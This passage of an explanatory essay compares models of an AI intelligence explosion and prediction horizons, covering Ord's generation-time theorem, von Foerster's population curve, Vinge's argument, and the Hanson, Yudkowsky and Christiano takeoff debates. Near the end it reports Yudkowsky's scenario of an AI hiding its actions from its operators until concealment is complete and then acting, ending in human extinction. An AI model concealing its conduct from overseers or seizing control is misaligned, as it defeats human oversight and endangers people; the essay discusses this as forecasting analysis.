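Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Trips of 1, ½, ¼ years and so on meet it because they total two years. Trips of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on also keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit. Both conditions are necessary, because large gains can't make up for too few trips, and even infinitely many trips add up to only a finite gain if the gains shrink fast enough.

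A can become infinite in a finite time even if the gains shrink with each trip around the loop, as long as they shrink slowly. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, but A never becomes infinite. In the second, the nth trip adds only 1/n to A but takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and A becomes infinite in a finite time.

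The loop that never reaches infinity can grow much faster for decades than the one that does. If A starts at 1, it reaches a number 620 digits long in just over two years in the first loop. In the second, A rises by only about 225 in the first 90 years and takes about a century to reach infinity. The theorem classifies growth by what happens in the limit, so it could badly mislead a forecaster who cares about the next ten years. Ord acknowledges that the theorem relies on an infinite range that no real process has, but hopes the division will still be natural in practice.

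### What a minimum generation time does

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gave the first model of this kind for AI. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the rate of this decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that society would spend the same amount each year on machines able to do their work. The machines make costs fall faster, so the same amount then buys more machines.

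Solomonoff's equations reach infinity at any level of spending. If one year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire human field, infinity arrives after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51, less than five times as long as with the full budget. By his cost estimates, the 11.11-year period would start around 2025. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down, but he thought that growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

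Ord uses a simpler version in which AI does all the research. The arithmetic is the same as in Chalmers's speed explosion, where the first doubling takes two years and growth reaches infinity at the end of year 4. Now suppose no doubling can take less than some minimum time, perhaps because engineers still have to build and test each generation of chips.

| Computer speed, compared with the start | People do all the research | AI does it, no minimum | Minimum of 3 months | Minimum of 6 months |
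|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3.5 | 2 times | 8 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| Year 4 | 4 times | infinite | 32 times | 16 times |
| Year 6 | 8 times | – | 8,192 times | 256 times |
| Year 10 | 32 times | – | 537 million times | 65,536 times |

With either minimum, growth no longer reaches infinity, and the end of the curve becomes an ordinary exponential, though a very fast one. With a minimum of three months, computers become 16 times as fast every year. The three AI loops are identical up to year 3.5, so data from those years could not show whether a minimum existed or how long it was.

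Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could fall to zero. Some loops in AI development take much longer than others. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But the quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI that repeatedly rewrites its scaffold will probably soon run out of improvements unless the model itself also gets better.

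If so, the slower loops limit the pace. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. These figures would be useful, but developers might struggle to define them because their teams work on several overlapping loops at once.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord considers a course with four phases quite plausible:

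1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work and generation times fall, so the growth rate climbs. This stretch is super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Research is fully automated, and A grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The start of the second phase could be hard to notice. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models a world in which people keep adding to knowledge at a steady rate while computers gradually overtake them. Each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If speed doubles every two years when people work alone, progress is only 10% faster than the human pace when computers contribute a tenth as much as people. In the model, computer speed becomes infinite less than seven years after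 that point, and two years after computers contribute as much as people.

Moravec called his link between knowledge and speed "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. Growth is only exponential if speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but it again reaches infinity in a finite time if speed rises with the square of knowledge. A minimum generation time would remove the infinity in this case too, but would barely change the inconspicuous early growth.

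The third phase depends on an assumption that Ord states but does not derive, that every trip around the loop multiplies A by the same factor. If each trip added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential even with a fixed generation time, though A would never reach infinity in finite time. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity but does not guarantee a steady exponential rate. A steady rate also requires the extra AI labour to balance the increasing difficulty of the research, which is the same balance that determines whether p is above or below 1.

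If growth settled at a faster pace, the effect would still be large. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

### Where growth might stop

The ceiling in the last phase could be at very different levels. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. A lower ceiling is the best intelligence that the energy and matter of one solar system can support. The best possible silicon chip may support much less than that, and even the best neural network may use the chip poorly. Training data could set another limit, since it leaves out much of what people know but never put into words. Ord adds that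 growth might stop below all of these limits because of some flaw in the AI that began it.

If an intelligence explosion can stall below the limits of intelligence, forecasts of what comes after it can't safely treat the resulting AI as perfectly rational or all-knowing. People sometimes do this because they assume a self-improving AI would stop only at those limits. If explosions can stall earlier, two that began from different systems might also end at different levels of intelligence.

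Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what could follow human-level AI, also expect growth to slow. They write that growth rates in finite natural systems typically fall long before any singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the product of better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). They expect sceptics to doubt the spending factor first. More advanced systems might need much more compute to run, and each further step in capability might take exponentially more of it. Tasks that still require people could become bottlenecks. Developers may run out of high-quality training data, though the report considers this fairly easy to overcome because AI systems can generate new data by acting in simulations and in the real world.

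The report gives no date for when friction would make growth level off. It calls a thousandfold increase in effective compute by the end of the decade credible, but says the current approach to AI may equally reach its natural limits by then. With a range that wide, knowing that growth must eventually level off does little to help anyone plan for the next few years.

### The population that was going to be infinite

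World population, Thorstad's example of rapid growth that did not last, once followed a curve that heads for infinity. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. The formula's typical error was about 7%. Because the power is so close to 1, the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Ord's version of Solomonoff's model follows the same curve, with the first doubling taking two of the four years and the second taking one of the remaining two. In the standard growth equation, both curves have an exponent p of about 2.

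The paper gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date when the population would become infinite. The day was a joke, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The year was a serious result of the fit, give or take five and a half years.

Von Foerster and colleagues also offered a reason to expect such a curve. They argued that people who can communicate form a coalition against nature, so a larger population protects and provides for its members better. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer put the idea in economic terms. More people come up with more ideas, better techniques allow the same land to feed more people, and the larger population has more ideas again. As Ord recounts, Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had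 been roughly proportional to its size, which produces a hyperbola. The mechanism closely resembles the AI feedback loop, with people in place of AI researchers.

According to the original calculations, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula was less accurate for the distant past. It put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

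The population growth rate stopped following the curve almost as soon as the paper appeared. It peaked in the 1960s, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, date the change from faster-than-exponential to slower-than-exponential growth to about 1970. But the number of people stayed close to the formula for two more decades. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. After that, the population quickly fell behind the formula. For the end of 2025 the formula gives about 205 billion people, but the actual population was a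 little over 8 billion.

A total responds slowly to a change in its growth rate, so population counts would have kept matching the formula for about twenty years after the acceleration ended. Anyone tracking the growth rate would have noticed much sooner. Similarly, an AI capability score might stay near an accelerating curve for some time after the acceleration stopped.

Ord's theorem explains why the population could never have followed the formula to the end. The generation time of a population is the average age of parents when their children are born, and it can't approach zero. According to Shendruk, the formula implied a doubling time of five years in 2016 and six months in late 2025, which is less than the length of a pregnancy. Growth slowed before it reached this biological limit because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says the model left out. A known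 limit therefore gives the latest date at which growth can leave the curve, but growth may leave it decades earlier because of something outside the model.

Von Foerster may not have been surprised. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that he meant it partly as a joke about the hopelessness of extrapolating from past data when a system can regulate itself. Von Foerster's paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate has since fallen by about half.

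Even good data from the period of acceleration could not have shown whether growth was heading for infinity. Zaccone and Trachenko compare two curves that both describe world population between 1929 and 1978 fairly well. One becomes infinite, perhaps as early as 2053, while the other grows astronomically large but always stays finite. Ord points out more generally that whether growth is singular depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can't settle the question unless we already know the form of the equation. He would still count a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

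The population loop broke at the link between prosperity and the number of people. The corresponding link in AI, from better algorithms to more AI researchers, also depends on choices. When a developer's models become cheaper to run, it can run more copies on research, but it can also serve more customers. This link may be more reliable than the human one, because copying an AI takes far less time and money than raising a child, and competition gives developers a reason to keep making copies. The length of the fit would not have helped anyone judge how reliable the human link was. The fit had held for more than nineteen centuries, and it failed about a decade after the last of the 24 estimates.

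## Why would superhuman intelligence put an end to prediction?

World population left von Foerster's curve because people made choices that the formula did not include. Vinge's case for a prediction horizon also turns on choices, those of minds smarter than the forecaster. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Once smarter-than-human minds exist, their decisions will shape the future.
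2. Knowing what a mind will decide takes a mind at least as smart.
3. No human forecaster is that smart.
4. So no human forecaster can know what the future will be like once such minds exist.

Vinge ran into the problem as a writer. After a story about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence, he tried to write something close to a sequel about an enhanced human. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account appears in the entry *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, an online reference work about AI.

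The conclusion is ambiguous, because "the future" covers several things that people try to forecast. Chess helps to separate them. Someone watching computers learn the game might try to predict

- which moves a computer will make (its actions),
- who will win (the outcome),
- how many moves the win will take (the rate of progress), or
- the year in which a computer will first beat the world champion (the date of the boundary).

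Step 2 directly concerns only the moves. The year a superhuman player first appears depends on work that human engineers do before then, so the argument doesn't make that year especially hard to predict. Vinge himself gave a range of dates, though he also expected that the event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. The argument extends to outcomes and rates only if predicting them requires knowing the moves.

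### Surprising moves, predictable results

Step 2 is convincing for predictions about moves. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict its next move could have played as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns this into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

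The proof rules out only the precise prediction of every decision, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance. Even a weak player can often guess that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. The proof also assumes that the forecaster works unaided. Someone with a second copy of a chess program can usually find its next move by running the copy, without becoming any better at chess.

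Outcomes behave differently. Under the Elo system, which rates chess players by their past results, a player who leads an opponent by D points can expect to score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system used in chess, the difference between two players' ratings determines their expected scores, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5, and the winner is then hardest to predict. A player rated 200 points higher has an expected score of 0.76, which rises to 0.91 at 400 points and 0.99 at 800. As the gap widens, the weaker player can predict the winner more reliably, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to predict.

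Yudkowsky discussed this pattern in two blog posts from October 2008. In one, *Expected Creative Surprises*, he wrote that an unexpected move by a superior player makes him more confident that he will lose. A reader objected that a random opponent's moves are also surprising, but they make you more confident that you will win. The objection is correct, and it helps show where the confidence comes from.

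Arbital compares Deep Blue with a hypothetical player called RandomBlue. At each turn, you write down the probability of every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect the move has an advantage you missed, whereas you would assume the same move by RandomBlue was a blunder.

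Your forecast of the result has to come from knowing that Deep Blue picks moves because they lead to a win and is good at finding them, since it can't come from forecasts of the moves themselves. Vinge's argument therefore has a gap, because it goes from a premise about decisions to a conclusion about the future as a whole.

The same thing happens outside chess. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. One reader found this unsurprising, because the same is true of a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, the room will stay at about that temperature, but nobody can say when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Thermostats aren't smarter than people, so actions can be harder to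 predict than results whenever something pursues a goal in changing conditions, whether or not it is smarter than the observer.

Another reader asked whether gravity is a genius, since a pinball takes an unpredictable path and still ends up in the hole. A third replied that you could work out where the ball will end up from the odds of each bounce, but you couldn't tell that Kasparov will win from an amateur's odds for each of Kasparov's moves. You would have to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

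### What you have to know about the mind

The chess reply therefore needs information that may be missing for a superhuman AI. *Belief in Intelligence* says the passenger has to know that the driver wants his friend to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. In chess, an observer knows the goal from the rules and the players' ratings from past games. Nobody has a record of results for minds far beyond the human level, and their goals might be obscure. Yampolskiy notes that people may know an AI's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", which can describe very different worlds.

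Even when forecasters understand an AI's goal, they can predict only the features of the outcome that the goal mentions. Someone who expects Kasparov to win a chess game still can't predict where the pieces will stand at the end. If a superhuman AI set out to cure a disease, forecasters could reasonably expect a cure, but they would not know what else the AI would change along the way. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority are unsafe or undesirable in themselves.

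The reply is also not much help in predicting speed. Elo ratings can be used to predict who will win a chess game, but not whether it will last 25 moves or 80. The driver can be expected to reach the airport on time only because the departure time is part of his goal. If AI systems took over AI research with the aim of building more capable successors, the same reasoning would suggest that they would succeed, but not whether the next doubling of efficiency would take a year or a month.

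Predicting that would require the growth equations, and Vinge's argument has some force here against the feedback model. The model's exponents for duplicated effort and for ideas getting harder to find come from the history of human research. Minds that do research in ways people never thought of could change both. An economist could measure the exponents accurately before the boundary and still have no good reason to assume they hold beyond it.

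### Guessing the means without the goal

Arbital calls this state of knowledge "Vingean uncertainty". When a program is smart enough, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The entry rejects the idea that people can know nothing about smarter minds. It also makes an exception for very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play, so a superintelligence couldn't surprise anyone by playing better.

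It also offers a way to predict something about a mind whose goals are unknown. Suppose explorers found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that the pipes were made of metal to keep their shape and that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals share many of the same means. Almost anything an agent might want is easier to get with more energy, resources or better information.

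Greater intelligence would be one of these shared means. Yampolskiy even says that all such intermediate goals reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. If that were true, forecasters could predict that superhuman AIs would keep improving themselves whatever their other goals, and Good's loop would continue past Vinge's boundary.

That goes well beyond what the argument supports. A means can be useful for nearly every goal without being worthwhile for a particular agent. An AI with a small task and a deadline might do better to finish the task than to redesign itself, and one that cared about keeping its present goals might hesitate to build a successor that could have different ones. Shared means give some reason to expect ambitious agents to improve themselves, but we can't infer from them when that would happen.

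How much a smarter mind can surprise people also depends on the domain. Yampolskiy discusses "strong cognitive uncontainability", in which an agent wins with options that people couldn't have invented and wouldn't recognise as winning if they saw them in advance. One supporting example is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. Chemistry, by contrast, is so well understood that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. It is much more dangerous to be confident about human psychology, because people know less about it and have often found its weaknesses surprising.

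### The 1998 exchange

Many of these objections are older than the terms for them. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's idea among people interested in the far future. According to Hanson's introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people and 13 sent comments. Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed for two weeks on the Extropians email list. I. J. Good was invited but did not comment.

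Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly. He argued that a mind that can reason abstractly and knows a lot about minds in general can understand much about a more capable one, perhaps slowly and with help from others. Groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member to grasp. Hanson thought the future was uncertain in the usual way, with no point beyond which prediction became impossible, and he complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point.

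In one of the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), the computer scientist Hal Finney compared people facing posthumans to insects facing people. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it keeps away from large animals, which works quite well against people who try to catch it. In the same way, people might predict a few aspects of posthuman behaviour that matter to them without understanding posthuman thought. The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because butterflies had a very long time to evolve in a world with large animals, and keeping away from people doesn't protect them when someone ploughs up their meadow.

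Nick Bostrom distinguished three ideas: very fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability. He doubted only the last. He argued that if nobody could know anything about the world after superintelligence, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because present actions would have no foreseeable effects. In forecasts that Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom said that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Since people would build the first superintelligence, one might predict the eventual shape of the world by working out what its builders valued.

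That last forecast applies the chess reply to the whole future and has the same weakness, because it requires the builders to give the machine their values. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could give it different ones. He also conceded that it might be hard to compute what the world would look like if it best satisfied a given value. The physicist Michael Nielsen made fewer assumptions. He thought that predictions might become much less reliable after AI came to dominate the world, but that people could still use the laws of physics to rule out some futures.

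Others questioned the assumption in step 1 that superhuman minds would shape everything. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected friction to slow any runaway and most of humanity to take no part in it. Nielsen compared people living among superhumans to bacteria living among people, who have never brought bacteria under control. Vinge found the comparison interesting and agreed that people and superhumans might live side by side. If they did, people would still shape some of the future, and that part would be about as predictable as the future is now.

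In his replies, Vinge conceded a good deal and reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence might be only a few years of progress away, and it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong version, in which superhumans are unknowable, but found the milder view increasingly plausible.

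He also described a superhuman mind that people might partly understand. Most of what happens in a human brain is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be quite small. A superhuman might have a self-aware part no deeper than a person's, along with far more powerful unconscious machinery, and would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People could follow what it wanted and roughly how it saw its situation, but not how it arrived at its ideas.

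Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and turned to the speed of change. Vinge had argued that progress would accelerate because computers can run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that a century of much faster computers had done little to speed it up further. Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking power to matter, and that this would change within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then, growth at the pace of computing might double output every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

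The two of them argued about returns, as Good's successors do, and both assumed one could estimate the pace of change after the boundary from trends. Vinge joined in, ranking his own scenarios by likelihood. He put a very fast takeoff first and, second, no singularity at all because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson eventually gave up on getting a more specific claim from him and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

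Hanson's verdict is a little harsh, since "less understandable" is a claim about forecasts as well as about change. But this weaker claim is much harder to test than "unknowable", because the test would have to compare the success of many forecasts from before and after the boundary, on questions of similar difficulty.

### Faster minds and deeper minds

Vinge's 1993 paper distinguishes two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a person's that runs faster, perhaps a million times faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind that is better in some way that speed can't supply. Vinge illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. The argument for a prediction horizon works much better for strong superhumanity than for weak superhumanity.

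A person given enough time could in principle reach any conclusion that a sped-up human mind reaches. Forecasters might have no chance of keeping up with such a mind, but only because they lack the time. Step 2 is the claim that they lack the ability, which is true only for strong superhumanity.

This matters for the feedback model because its simplest version adds more AI researchers, not smarter ones. If the AIs started at the human level, such a loop could run for many doublings without producing a single mind that a person couldn't understand, though their combined work might be more than one person could understand. Damien Sullivan, another of the 1998 commentators, pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that a company's chief executive makes decisions based on far more thinking than one person could keep in mind. On this view, people have long lived among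 superhuman intelligences and still forecast what companies will do. Those forecasts are often wrong, but people don't generally conclude that companies are beyond human understanding.

### Roden's version

The philosopher David Roden argues that foresight has limits, but his argument doesn't rank minds by intelligence. In his essay "The Disconnection Thesis" (2012), which he later expanded into the book *Posthuman Life* (2014), he starts from Vinge's scenario and asks what would make a being posthuman. He uses the term "wide" human for the system made up of people and the tools, institutions and other things that depend on them and serve purposes in their societies. A technological descendant of this system becomes posthuman when it gains the power to act independently and drops out of the system, whether or not it is smarter than people.

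Roden thinks disconnection emerges over time, by which he means that nobody could deduce the result from the starting conditions and the process has to run before anyone can know it. People therefore can't say in advance what posthumans would be like or whether their existence would be good. To find out, they would have to watch posthumans appear, or become posthuman themselves.

This version avoids the goldfish objection. Roden can accept that people might come to understand posthumans by studying them, because his limit applies to knowledge in advance, which is the kind a forecaster needs.

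But the thesis holds only if disconnection is unpredictable on the scale that forecasters care about, and this doesn't follow from having to let the process run to learn the details. Yampolskiy cites a result about cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of them, the only way to find the state of each cell is to run the program. But Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that the large-scale behaviour of such systems can be predictable, and sometimes even simple to compute. Posthumans might likewise be strange in detail but fairly regular in how much energy they use or how fast they spread.

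Roden's boundary could also come much later than Vinge's. An AI that designs its own successors on a company's chips and for the company's purposes still belongs to the wide human system, however intelligent it is. Disconnection would therefore limit forecasts of an intelligence explosion only if the AIs stopped working under human direction and started to act for themselves.

### Forecasts from past the event horizon

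In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", which opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In Vinge's sense, this would mean that forecasts had stopped working or were about to, but Altman still makes several dated forecasts. He writes that 2025 had brought agents able to do real cognitive work, that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s.

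There is no contradiction if Altman is using the image in a different sense. In physics, an event horizon is a boundary that nobody outside can see past, and also one that nothing can cross back over. Altman seems to mean the second, that the process can no longer be reversed. Elsewhere the essay is closer to the other two schools. He describes the use of AI in AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is Good's loop at an early stage. He also says that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve", which is Kurzweil's picture.

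Altman's dated forecasts also concern the years before what he calls superintelligence, which he thought was close but had not been built. Vinge made forecasts about that period too. Altman's essay is much less specific about later years. He writes that the 2030s will probably be wildly different from any earlier time, and that nobody knows how far beyond the human level AI can go, but also that people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Vinge would expect forecasts to lose detail in this way as they approach superhuman intelligence. However, most forecasts lose detail as they reach further ahead, even on subjects where nobody expects a superhuman mind to appear.

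## What should we observe if each model is right?

Altman's vagueness about the 2030s is therefore weak evidence about whether Vinge's boundary exists. An observation that one model predicts and another rules out would be better evidence. The table lists such observations for the baseline, three versions of the feedback model and two versions of the prediction-horizon model.

A loop below the threshold cannot sustain its own acceleration. A gradual loop above it speeds up over years, while a sudden loop makes a large jump in capability within weeks or hours. Under the weak horizon, forecasts get worse once smarter-than-human AI exists, and under the strong horizon they fail altogether. "Research gained" means how much research speeds up for a given increase in AI capability.

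| | Capability growth with compute and staff fixed | Doubling times | Generation times | Research gained per step of capability | Forecast errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth exponential change | Steady or slowing | Constant | No particular trend | Too little to change the trend | Modest, in both directions |
| Feedback loop below the threshold | Continues at a falling percentage rate | Lengthen once AI does the research | May fall, then level off | Less than the harder problems take away | Forecasts that extend an early speed-up are too high |
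| Gradual loop above the threshold | Percentage rate rises | Shorten step by step | Probably fall over months or years | More than the harder problems take away | Exponential forecasts are too low by a growing margin |
| Sudden loop | Ordinary, then a leap | Ordinary, then collapse | Collapse to days or less | Little up to some level, then a great deal | Modest until the leap, then enormous |
| Prediction horizon, weak form | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Rise after the boundary, whatever model the forecaster uses |
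| Prediction horizon, strong form | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | After the boundary, forecasts do no better than guesses |

The blanks in the last two rows mean that a horizon is compatible with any of the growth patterns above it. Evidence that a loop is accelerating therefore doesn't count for or against Vinge's model.

Both a gradual loop and a horizon would produce forecast errors, but the direction of the errors helps to tell them apart. If a loop is speeding up, forecasts that extend exponential curves will keep coming in too low, and a better growth equation can correct them. Beyond a horizon, forecasts should miss in both directions, and no equation should remove the errors.

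Doubling times can also shrink towards zero while generation times stay the same, if each round brings a larger gain than the last. As Ord notes, doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much it achieves, so quadrupling every two seconds gives the same doubling time as doubling every second.

### A leap or a gradual speed-up

Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating the speed of the loop in 2008, and their debate was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", by which he meant a fast, local increase in capability over weeks or hours (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). One AI would become far smarter than anything else around and could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop.

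Hanson also expected very fast change eventually, but AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes the process he envisioned as more gradual and more spread out. His evidence was the history of economic growth. According to figures quoted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another change of that size would bring a doubling every month, or possibly every week.

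Yudkowsky and Hanson could agree on how fast growth becomes and still predict different paths to it. If Yudkowsky is right, one AI leaves its rivals behind while the world economy looks normal. If Hanson is right, no single project gets far ahead, and the speed-up appears in world output.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the gradual view testable in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% he used for ordinary growth.

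Christiano called this a "slow takeoff", but it can be very fast. In the growth equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, where p is the growth exponent. Output that follows the equation passes his test if each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the previous one, which is true for any p up to 3. Von Foerster's population curve, which has an exponent of about 2 and reaches infinity in 2026, would have counted as slow. AISafety.info reports that Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

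Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would change the world almost as much, so he expects the economy to be growing very quickly already when the better one arrives.

In a debate with Christiano about the essay, Yudkowsky accepted the first step and rejected the second (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He wrote that an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but it was not producing almost as much power. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, added little to earlier AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go-playing ability. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he called human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet.

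He added that an AI's surroundings can contain thresholds even if its abilities grow smoothly. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but it might act as soon as it could hide everything. Regulation could also keep a capable AI out of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval causes most of the delay. He mainly expected world output to grow at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone.

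Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example in his essay, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their usefulness, whereas AI developers work directly on usefulness and so should improve it more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because it shows only that the two cases differ. He thought human evolution did show that a small change in design can extend a mind's abilities to a great many new tasks.

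Yudkowsky's examples show that gradual technical progress can have sudden effects, but not how often it does. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only between 10,000 BC and 3,000 BC, around the spread of farming. The Industrial Revolution, which Hanson counts as the same kind of change as the spread of farming, was preceded by the slower doubling. This favours Christiano, although estimates of world output in 10,000 BC are necessarily rough, and neither transition involved machines improving machines.

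Christiano's test is also asymmetric. A four-year doubling would refute Yudkowsky's main expectation, but years of ordinary growth would not refute either view, since both a sudden loop and the smooth baseline predict ordinary growth before any leap.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the possibility that even steady progress in AI could fail the test. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and its output quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. Total output begins its first one-year doubling after about four and a half years. The first four-year doubling ends about four months after that, too late to count. AI's output grew at a constant rate throughout, but this had little effect on total growth until AI had become a large part of the economy.

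A leap in AI capability would not prove Good's model right. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement by human researchers could produce jumps that large before recursive self-improvement begins. To attribute a leap to recursive self-improvement, we would need to know whether humans or AI systems had done the research.

### Vinge's signs

Vinge gave his own list of symptoms in 1993. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until the technological unemployment that others had long predicted arrived. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon be commonplace. Other creative people would run into the difficulty that science-fiction writers already had. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

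These signs show that machines are becoming more capable, which is consistent with every row of the table. An AI that improved at a steady exponential rate would also take over skilled jobs. For hardware, Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* associates the singularity with exponential growth that lasts long enough to create our successors. Before the singularity, that curve is the same as the baseline.

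Vinge's signs of failure are more useful, because they would be evidence against his model. "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993) considers whether machine intelligence might be impossible, or the brain might be far more powerful than most researchers believed. In either case, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work that further progress required.

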